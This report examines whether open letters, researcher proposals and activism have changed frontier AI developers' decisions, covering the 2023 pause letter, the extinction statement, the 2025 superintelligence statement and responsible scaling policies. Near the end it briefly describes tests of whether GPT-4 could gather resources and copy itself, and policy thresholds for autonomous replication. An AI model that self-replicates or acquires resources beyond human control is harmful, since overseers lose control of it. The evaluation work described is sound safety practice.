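# How responsive frontier AI leaders have been to outside persuasion

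## What would show that outsiders changed a company's decision?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many outsiders have tried to change what these companies do, usually to make them slow down, test more or disclose more. Researchers have proposed safety rules, governments have asked for promises, and campaigners have written open letters and protested. It is hard to establish whether any of this worked, because a company that changes course after a letter may have done so for other reasons.

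### Who decides

Few people can start, stop or delay a major training run, even counting the boards, chief scientists and large investors who share some of the power with company leaders. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet, Google's parent company), Elon Musk runs xAI and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, reported Altman's related fear that control of AI could become too concentrated. In October 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, described the leading companies as creating a national structure to govern themselves. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, object that firms competing for capital and strategic advantage still largely decide how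 fast to proceed.

Because so few people make these decisions, persuasion looks easy. Changing a law takes a majority in a legislature, whereas changing a release date might take convincing one chief executive. Events in September 2026 offer some support for this. Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow its pace, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Amodei is not an outsider, so the episode illustrates only how few people need to agree. By early October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were launching new products again.

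Concentrated decision-making also has a drawback for outsiders. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, points out that, compared with states, corporations limit influence over decisions to a few elite managers and offer non-shareholders fewer ordinary channels of access. A chief executive, for example, has no constituents and doesn't have to answer letters from the public.

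### Persuasion and the causes that resemble it

Outside persuasion here means an attempt by people who do not work for a company to change its decisions by argument, appeal or publicity, without the power to compel the company. Other causes can produce the same visible change in a decision.

Leverage is the power to harm a company's interests, for example through law, contracts or loss of customers. An official who asks a company to share its test results is using persuasion if she has no such power, but leverage if she can block its sales, however politely she asks. Real cases often mix the two, since a request from someone who might legislate next year carries an implied threat.

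Employees can also change a company's decisions, because the company needs them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa note that current Anthropic researchers publicly echoed parts of his concern. If Anthropic changed a policy in response, its employees would deserve much of the credit, even if outsiders had been making the same complaint for years.

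Investors have votes, but holding shares does not by itself get a request granted. Booth, Black and Giblin (2025), in *Activists Find Winning Strategy in Surprise First Half*, counted 91 demands for board representation at US companies in the first half of 2025, and activist investors won at least one seat in 64 of them, or about 70 percent. The success rate is much lower across investor campaigns of every kind. S&P Global's *Investor Activism Activity Hits Record High in 2024* (2025) reports that 15 percent of that year's 1,210 campaigns settled or succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, so a campaigner cannot buy a few shares on the open market and put a proposal to their annual meetings.

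Events such as an accident, a security breach, or a rival's surprise release can also explain a company's decision. They are the hardest explanations to separate from persuasion because they often make an old argument newly convincing. If a company adopts a long-standing proposal the week after an accident, the accident probably explains the timing, though the proposal may still have shaped what the company did.

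### A scale of response and five tests of cause

The scale below and the tests that follow it are original to this report. The scale measures how far a company moved, regardless of who moved it.

1. A statement: leaders say in public that they agree, or that they will consider the matter.
2. A written policy: the company puts the change into a document that others can later hold against it, such as a frontier safety framework, which links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards.
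3. A costly action: the company gives up revenue, time or competitive position.
4. A costly action still in force a year later.

A company that refuses or does nothing is not placed on the scale. Because a delay is temporary, it reaches the fourth step only if the company shows the same restraint with its next comparable model. No action begun within the past year can reach that step yet. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) similarly sorts the effects of social movements on firms into concrete concessions, symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures.

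The tests concern cause.

1. Timing. The decision should come after the request, and the company should not already have planned it.
2. Match. The change should resemble what the outsiders asked for in its particulars. A general turn towards "more safety" matches almost any demand, so it supports none in particular.
3. The company's reason. What leaders wrote in private at the time is worth more than what they said in public. Thanking respected critics is good publicity, and denying their influence discourages the next campaign.
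4. Cost. A company may take a cheap or profitable step for its own reasons. An expensive one suggests that something pushed it, though not who did.
5. Rival explanations. Leverage, staff, investors, events and plain commercial interest each need ruling out, or at least weighing.

An invented case shows how the two fit together. In March, forty academics publish a letter asking a company, Halden AI, to give outside testers sixty days with every new model before release. In April, Halden's chief executive calls the letter thoughtful. In June, the company adds a line to its safety framework saying that outside testers will see each major model before release, but not for how long. Halden has announced that it will release its next model on 14 July. On 10 July, thieves copy part of its customer database, and two days later Halden postpones the release to 1 September and gives the testers those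 seven weeks. Meanwhile, a competitor signs two customers Halden had been trying to win. The following summer, Halden releases another model after nine days of testing.

On the scale, the April remark is a statement, the June line is a written policy and the postponement is a costly action. Halden does not reach the fourth step because of the nine days a year later, although the line is still in its framework.

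Cause has to be judged separately for each decision. The June line came after the letter, took up its main idea and can't be explained by a breach, so the letter probably led to it. But the line cost Halden almost nothing, and the company may have wanted it for its own marketing. The letter probably did not cause the postponement, though it shaped how Halden used the delay. The postponement was expensive and its 49 days are close to the sixty that the academics wanted, but the theft came two days earlier and gave Halden sufficient reason to wait. A booking for the testers with a June date could change this conclusion.

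### What research on activism has found

Scholars have studied the same question in other industries, often by examining boycotts. A boycott is a form of leverage because it threatens sales, but the evidence suggests that most of its influence comes from publicity.

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, analysed which companies conceded to boycotts reported in major US national newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Sources differ on the share that did. The Scholars Strategy Network's profile, *Brayden King*, gives 25 percent, while NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* quotes his business school's count of 53 of 144 firms, or 37 percent. King later wrote that past studies, including his own, put the share of prominent boycotts that win some concession at "at least a quarter", which is consistent with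 both figures.

Some of these concessions were modest. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over a television advertisement that Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35 percent increase in its budget for minority businesses. A frontier developer that held back a flagship model could lose its lead, which is a much larger sacrifice than dropping an advertisement. A quarter to a third is therefore probably too high a rate to expect for the larger requests that outsiders make of AI companies.

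Companies conceded more often when the press covered a boycott heavily, and the effect grew if the company's reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no statistically significant difference, according to the Kellogg School of Management. A follow-up study in 2011 looked at share prices in 133 boycotts of 177 firms. Kellogg's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that prices fell by an average of half a percent after the announcement, and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage if the boycott endured. Some of the correlation between coverage and concessions may arise because reporters write more about campaigns that already look likely to win.

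Customers seem to have less influence than one would expect. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King says in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*. Danye Wang, an accounting scholar, found a similar pattern in newer data on store visits and card purchases from more than 500 firms between 2018 and 2020. In the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more*, she concludes that consumer campaigns rarely succeed and that stockholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power. Both can be right because Wang measured shopping and King measured concessions. Most shoppers carry on as before, but a minority of companies still give way to protect their reputations.

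A company's response also depends on who is asking. *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action* (Eesley and Lenox, 2006) examines more than 600 actions by secondary stakeholders, which are groups such as activists that make requests of a firm without being part of its business. It proposes that the power, legitimacy and urgency of a demand depend on the combination of group, request and firm, which would mean that the same group can succeed with one company and fail with the next. According to *What drives firm response to stakeholders?*, Boston College's summary of research on the same question, firms responded better to groups with more money, to issues that the public appeared to consider legitimate, and to campaigns that targeted several companies at once. This last finding is relevant to AI, where a developer would rather not act alone.

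Companies also respond to boycotts without conceding. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 pairings of a boycott with a target, again from 1990 to 2005, and counted the press releases in which each firm advertised its good works in the six months before and after the boycott's announcement. The average rose from 2.42 to 3.37, while the firms' other press releases showed no significant change. To check that this was not a general trend, they compared the targets with similar large firms that nobody had boycotted, and the increase held up. It was larger where the boycott drew more coverage. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott; the firms were changing the subject. The match test keeps an observer from mistaking such announcements for responses to the demand and crediting the boycotters with something they never asked for.

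Companies sometimes change years after the pressure begins. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large US firms from 1993 to 2009. Firms that activists targeted often were more likely to set up a board committee on social responsibility or publish a report on it, and firms that had these committees or reports then became more receptive to shareholder proposals on social issues. The main example is Nike, which resisted accusations of sweatshop labour for years, then adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999 after protests at more than 40 universities. It carried out over 600 audits in the next five years. On the scale above, that is a written policy followed by a costly action that lasted. The researchers call the case anecdotal and raise the possibility that companies that had opened up were later tightening access again.

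Such lags weaken the timing test. In 2011 McDonald's shareholders voted down an activist proposal to replace the company's foam cups. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?*, the company began using paper cups in its US stores within two years. The change closely matched the activists' request, but over two years other causes, such as changing prices or customers' tastes, could have led to it.

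### Visible successes and unseen persuasion

Researchers can count only what somebody recorded, which weakens all of these studies. Baron (2003) remarked that the boycotts people remember are generally the ones that worked, and that complete data would probably show most boycotts failing. McDonnell and King, who built their sample from six national newspapers, accept that it probably lacks boycotts with little or no coverage, and they think it likely that none of those targets responded. The choice of newspaper also affects which protests are counted. Columbia Journalism Review's *To the Ramparts* describes research on protests against public corporations between 1962 and 1990, in which the *Wall Street Journal* covered only 6 percent of the protests that the *New York Times* did.

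Unreported failures can make boycotts look much more successful than they are. Suppose newspapers report 100 boycotts, of which 25 succeed. If another 100 went unreported and all failed, the true success rate is 12.5 percent, half the reported rate. Activists may also choose targets they expect to beat, in which case their success rate is a poor guide to how an average company would respond. *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) modelled both the selection of targets and the firms' responses in US environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003. The same biases affect the evidence on AI companies. Campaigners publicise their wins, and developers announce the safeguards they add but seldom the requests they turn down.

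Private persuasion, by contrast, tends to be undercounted. A researcher may talk a chief scientist out of an experiment, or an official may get a release date moved with a phone call. Neither side has much reason to disclose this, since the outsider wants to keep her access and the company prefers to present the decision as its own. In 2003 Gillette conceded to a shareholder proposal on environmental risk, and the proponents withdrew it before the annual meeting. McDonnell, King and Soule could trace that case because shareholder proposals leave a public record. A private AI company has no such proposals, and if it quietly decides not to build a model, there is no announced date from which to measure a delay.

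Lawsuits, leaks and departing employees occasionally reveal some of this, but they are a poor sample because they mostly expose decisions that people fought over. A true claim of private influence may therefore be impossible to verify. Such cases should be recorded as "unknown", because counting them as successes would reward people who boast, and counting them as failures would penalise people who keep confidences.

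## What did the open letters asking for a pause achieve?

Open letters are easier to judge than private conversations, because the demand, the date and the signatures are public. Three letters about advanced AI drew the most attention. In March 2023 the signatories of the first asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May 2023 another group asked people only to acknowledge a risk of extinction from AI. In October 2025 the organisers of the first letter asked for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No frontier developer announced a halt in response to any of them, so the case for the letters depends on their effect on governments, the press and public opinion.

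### The pause letter, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in mid-March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

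The organisers also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. The organisers replied that the point had come, in effect asking OpenAI to act now on something it had already partly accepted.

By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed, and *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) later put the total above 30,000. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, advised on the text and signed it. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, three DeepMind research scientists and the heads of some smaller AI companies, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. The early list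 was unreliable because somebody leaked the letter before publication and pranksters added false names, as the Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

Sam Altman responded in April at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance" about where a pause was needed (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier draft of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Altman said, "We are not and won't for some time," and called the letter "sort of silly" in that sense, according to Gizmodo.

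If Altman was right that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, the company was already doing part of what the signatories wanted. That does not show it was responding to them, because its plan seems to have come first and Altman mentioned it to rebut the letter. He did not say how long OpenAI would wait, and no outsider could check his claim. His remark also did not cover a model that surpassed GPT-4 under another name. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but that date does not reveal when training began. Altman also pointed out that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for six months after training it. That delay came before the letter, and it postponed the release of a finished model rather than the training of the next one.

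The six months ran out in September 2023 without a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that the companies admitted the risks and the possible need for a pause but would not say when or how a slowdown might happen. The Institute wrote a list of questions and urged journalists and the public to put them to the companies. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale. That count covers more than two years, so it is weak evidence about the six months themselves, but it shows there was no lasting restraint at the threshold the signatories chose.

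The pause letter made headlines around the world, but no developer made any concession in response, although the same kind of coverage had helped King's boycotters. The most likely explanation is that the letter asked for so much.

### Musk signs, then founds xAI

Musk's signature did the letter some harm. He signed at about the time he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, and he launched it in July 2023, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended. Founding xAI did not break the terms of the letter, which covered only training beyond GPT-4, but it made him a competitor of the companies he had asked to pause. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the rival developer Inflection AI, told reporters that he looked "a little bit askance" at this, according to Fortune (2023).

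Musk's remarks suggest that he never treated the letter as binding on anyone. In June 2023 he said that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). During the later legal fight over OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked him why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. A rival who suspected that some signatories wanted time to catch up could point to him, but the suspicion does not fit most of the others, who were academics with no model to train.

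### The extinction statement, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained in *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show publicly how many experts shared that concern.

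This time Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta", according to the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*. Bengio signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, who had not been among the pause letter's prominent names. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which avoided the false names that had appeared on the March letter. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19, and that institutions should be ready before AI caused a comparable shock. He took cooperation over nuclear weapons as the model.

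Three companies reached the first step on the scale of response, a statement, when their leaders signed. The organisers had asked for nothing more, and named no law, deadline or threshold. The statement probably changed few leaders' minds. The pause letter's footnotes had already cited a January 2023 article in which Hassabis urged caution about AI and a March interview in which Altman admitted to being "a little bit scared". The center obtained a short, joint version of views that these men had expressed separately.

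That version has since been useful to campaigners. When Russell defended the 2025 statement, he described superintelligence as a technology that its own developers say has a significant chance of causing human extinction. It's harder for a company to dismiss that fear as science fiction when its chief executive has signed a one-sentence statement about it.

### Why leaders signed a warning but not a pause

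The two letters of 2023 came ten weeks apart, so changing circumstances explain little of the difference in how leaders responded to them. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, declined to sign the first because he did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem, but he signed the second. Altman also signed the second after criticising the first, and neither man had to change his mind about the danger to do so.

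The most obvious difference is that a pause would have taken six months of work from a developer, while signing a statement of risk required nothing. The pause letter was also addressed to the labs, while a "global priority" is everyone's responsibility, which in practice means mostly governments'. A chief executive could sign the statement and then wait for legislators to act.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, supposed in its FAQs that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to go on training larger models. It argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The argument has some merit, since a developer that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. But the letter contained no procedure for bringing the companies together or for catching one that cheated. The organisers suggested only that a limit might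 apply to training runs above some amount of computation.

But competition is a better explanation for why nobody stopped than for why so few leaders signed. The signatories were asking for a pause that included all key developers, so a leader could have signed and kept training until the others agreed. That would have been close to a conditional commitment, a promise to stop if others did. Leaders may have feared that signing would bring pressure to go first. Some also disagreed with the proposal. Altman wanted a more exact account of where to pause, and a leader could sincerely doubt that six months would produce rules good enough to justify the delay.

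The Institute cited a precedent from the 1970s, when scientists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on rules for them in 1975. Competition had greatly changed the problem since then. Those 1970s scientists were not racing one another to sell a product, and they could expect to resume on equal terms.

### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

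The third letter, published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day. The institute soon reported almost 65,000, and a later count on its website is 134,015.

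The organisers had sought support from across the political spectrum. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon (a former adviser to Donald Trump), Susan Rice (Barack Obama's national security adviser), evangelical leaders, actors and Prince Harry. Mostaque signed again, as did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The names that the Institute publicised include no chief executive of those four companies or of xAI, although Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 warning.

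In theory, the ban would have had little effect on AI companies at first. Russell said the proposal was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, pointed out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the ban's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own reasoning it would hardly slow AI for some time. But the organisers noted in their introduction that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade. A chief executive who signed would have had to explain to investors and staff why the company was trying to build something its leader wanted banned.

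Some of the most developed objections came from people who work on policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that any concrete version of the ban would be much less pleasant to sign than the slogan. He thought somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless the world coordinated to prevent it, and that such coordination would create an organisation with essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, then advising the White House on AI, agreed with Ball and called the appeal a "Stop AI" letter. Ball particularly objected to the condition that safety be shown first, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it.

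Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and president of the Institute, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice. Ball's argument is stronger, since inspectors can find a child in a factory, while no one has an agreed test for whether a training run will produce superintelligence. Mowshowitz accepted that the statement was not a detailed policy but thought it didn't need to be, because its purpose was to show how many people opposed a rush.

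This also makes the third letter's effect hard to test. It has no deadline, and no company could yet have clearly gone against it. Apart from individual employees signing it, the developers did nothing in the following months that stands out as a response.

### Did the letters work indirectly?

Tegmark considers the pause letter a success. Six months after its publication, he told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He gave a similar verdict in The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter still thinks a pause is*. Organisers who have missed their target have an obvious motive to say that they were aiming at something else, and the FAQs published in the letter's first days do describe the "central hope" as a pause by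 the competing companies. But the FAQs also mention channelling political will, so the wider aim was there from the beginning, though less prominently than Tegmark later remembered.

There is some direct evidence that the letter reached institutions. Within days UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, used it to urge member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. In the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The evidence for larger claims is weaker. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with helping to make deep fears about AI respectable, then listed what followed: polls showing that voters were worried, safety commitments that the White House obtained from companies, and a rush among regulators from Europe to China.

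Most of these had other causes. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had frightened and impressed people before the letter, which was itself a reaction to them. The European Union's AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute (2024) celebrated among the year's progress, was already on the Institute's list of causes in March 2023, and lawmakers had been working on it for years. The White House commitments came soon enough after the letter to pass the timing test, but they did not pass the test of match. Aguirre himself called them "not nearly up to the task". He placed his hopes in the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 and in American legislation in 2024. The summit took place, but Congress passed no general AI safety law in 2024.

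The organisers have more numbers on public opinion than on anything else, though they commissioned some of them. In the poll published with the 2025 statement, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark inferred from the second figure that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but people can oppose the absence of rules without opposing the race, and others may have had no opinion. A poll of 1,004 likely voters in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) found that 69 percent supported a prohibition. Neither poll shows that a letter changed anybody's view.

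Developers seem to care about public opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2025 statement, remembers hearing there that the company needed to win the public over to highly capable AI, or angry people would stop the company from building it. This is one man's memory, but it suggests a plausible way for letters to influence developers indirectly, by changing public opinion.

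Laws would be a more solid result. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar American legislation. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, cites the 2025 statement as a sign of the political momentum behind such a ban. The bills match the statement closely, but Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, had been taking a draft bill round congressional offices for months. He also calls the outcry over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a prime opportunity. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that when Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban in 2026, she asked how many more engineers and scientists at the companies would have to warn the country. The letters may have given politicians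 a demand to adopt, but the urgency came largely from insiders and accidents.

### The charge that they were advertising

Several critics think that the letters did harm. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whose 2021 paper the pause letter's organisers had cited as evidence of risk, objected with others that the letter promoted a science-fiction future and distracted from problems that AI was already causing. Others accused the signatories of exaggerating what language models could do. Suspicion of exaggeration grew when company leaders signed the extinction statement, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The warning implied that AI was powerful, and these leaders were raising money to build it.

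The Future of Life Institute answered that AI systems were already competitive with humans at many tasks, and conceded that it might be wrong about what came next. The charge that the signatories had overrated the technology's prospects looks much weaker in 2026 than it did in 2023. The separate charge that they were advertising AI could be true even if every signatory was sincere. Companies and consumers adopted AI faster in the six months after the pause letter, as Albergotti noted, but they had already been rushing to adopt it. Axios thought the debate had deepened public unease, which would make it poor advertising to voters, whatever its effect on investors. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on either group.

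Some people who share the organisers' aims, or at least their interest in the subject, have a different complaint. Hoffman, himself a developer, told Axios that the signatories were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with developers, whose cooperation they would need. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, did not sign the pause letter but was glad at the time that it existed, and now calls that a mistake. He thinks it weakened the better statement that followed, and that opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who raises the danger, as though all of them had wanted a halt in 2023. It is doubtful that the letter weakened the later statement, since three leading chief executives signed that statement only ten weeks after the letter. His claim about opponents is more persuasive, and Krishnan's "Stop AI" label for a much narrower text is an example.

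Amodei's essay of September 2026 came three and a half years after the pause letter and followed security incidents and Coxon's resignation, so the letter deserves little credit for it. When Musk endorsed the essay, he said he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time", according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). He did not explicitly commit xAI to the independent evaluators Amodei had proposed.

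## Which proposals from outside researchers did companies adopt?

The pause letter asked companies to stop development. In the same year, a small group of researchers proposed a rule for deciding when to stop, which companies could adopt without stopping immediately. Most large developers now have some written version of it. Companies have also adopted outside ideas about testing, models' written reasoning and even the welfare of AI systems, though these outside researchers often had friends or former colleagues at the companies, or later worked for them.

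### The responsible scaling policy

ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that each developer publish a responsible scaling policy. The policy would state which capabilities the company could handle safely with its current protections and when it would be too dangerous to continue. ARC Evals was part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, until it became an independent organisation called METR in December 2023.

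METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a future model that might be able to guide a would-be terrorist through the biology needed to start a pandemic. Its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If the developer couldn't block the misuse, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would have to stop developing models with that capability until its security improved. A good policy would set such limits in advance, schedule tests to catch the warning signs, prepare the company to pause, and let outsiders check that it was keeping its word.

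METR designed the idea to appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought the fear premature. Development could continue until dangerous capabilities appeared, and would then halt. METR also said that a company might in some cases carry on past that point if it believed its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and had tried everything else, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

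Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's public explanation, so the explanation can't have persuaded the company. But ARC Evals had already been advising it in private. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach that inspired its own.

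Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind. It wrote the self-copying test in consultation with ARC Evals, which specialised in such tests. A model that succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks would count as ASL-3. A general turn towards caution wouldn't produce a rule that specific, so the policy easily passes the test of match.

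Other factors may explain why Anthropic adopted its policy. The company also cited government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* linked the policy to the British government's call for something similar. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety and might have written some policy without outside help. ARC Evals probably influenced the policy's form more than Anthropic's willingness to have one. Adoption also caused little disruption, as Anthropic assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude, its AI model.

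The proposers already had ties to company leaders. Christiano had led a safety team at OpenAI while Dario Amodei was a research executive there. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, helped METR develop and pitch the idea while he was a senior figure at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025 to work on it.

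### How the policy spread, and what fell out

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) claims that its example encouraged both, and that they followed "within a few months", although DeepMind took eight. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that DeepMind's framework followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", which was the British government's name for the idea. DeepMind released the framework the week before an AI summit in Seoul, where the company planned to discuss it, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. The summit probably influenced the release date more than Anthropic's example did.

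At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR offered the others example drafts and advice. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, while METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The influence is visible in a later version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, where a footnote directs readers to METR's index and to the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

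What companies wrote varied a good deal. The counts below come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| What the policy contains | Companies, of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some plan for accountability | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
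| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Almost all the companies adopted the parts of METR's proposal that resemble ordinary product safety, but a third of the policies don't include a willingness to halt development, which was the core of the proposal. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, whereas xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR's table records only what the policies contain, so it isn't evidence that a company would follow them.

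The self-copying test, ARC Evals' most recognisable contribution, did not last everywhere. By late 2025, METR listed three dangers covered by Anthropic's policy (weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research and cyberattacks), and autonomous replication was no longer among them. The general approach of requiring safeguards once a model has a dangerous capability lasted longer than the specific test its inventors knew most about.

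Soon after DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, criticised it. DeepMind's announcement contained no explicit promise to pause, and said that its safeguards should take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks". METR counted the third version among the eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, so DeepMind moved towards the critics' position. It is harder to say whether the critics caused the change, because regulators and competitors were pushing in the same direction.

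### Testing by outsiders before release

Companies adopted a second idea from Christiano's group, letting independent researchers examine a model before its public release. OpenAI gave ARC Evals early access to GPT-4 and reported the results when it released the model in March 2023. The testers checked whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself, and found it ineffective at doing so. They did not have the final version and could not train the model further to see whether it would do better.

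Later that year, for *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues spent nine hours screening what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had said about various proposals. All three supported independent evaluation before release, which the researchers had phrased as a mandate. On the scale of response, this support counts as a statement, and the companies gave up little by making it because no mandate was close.

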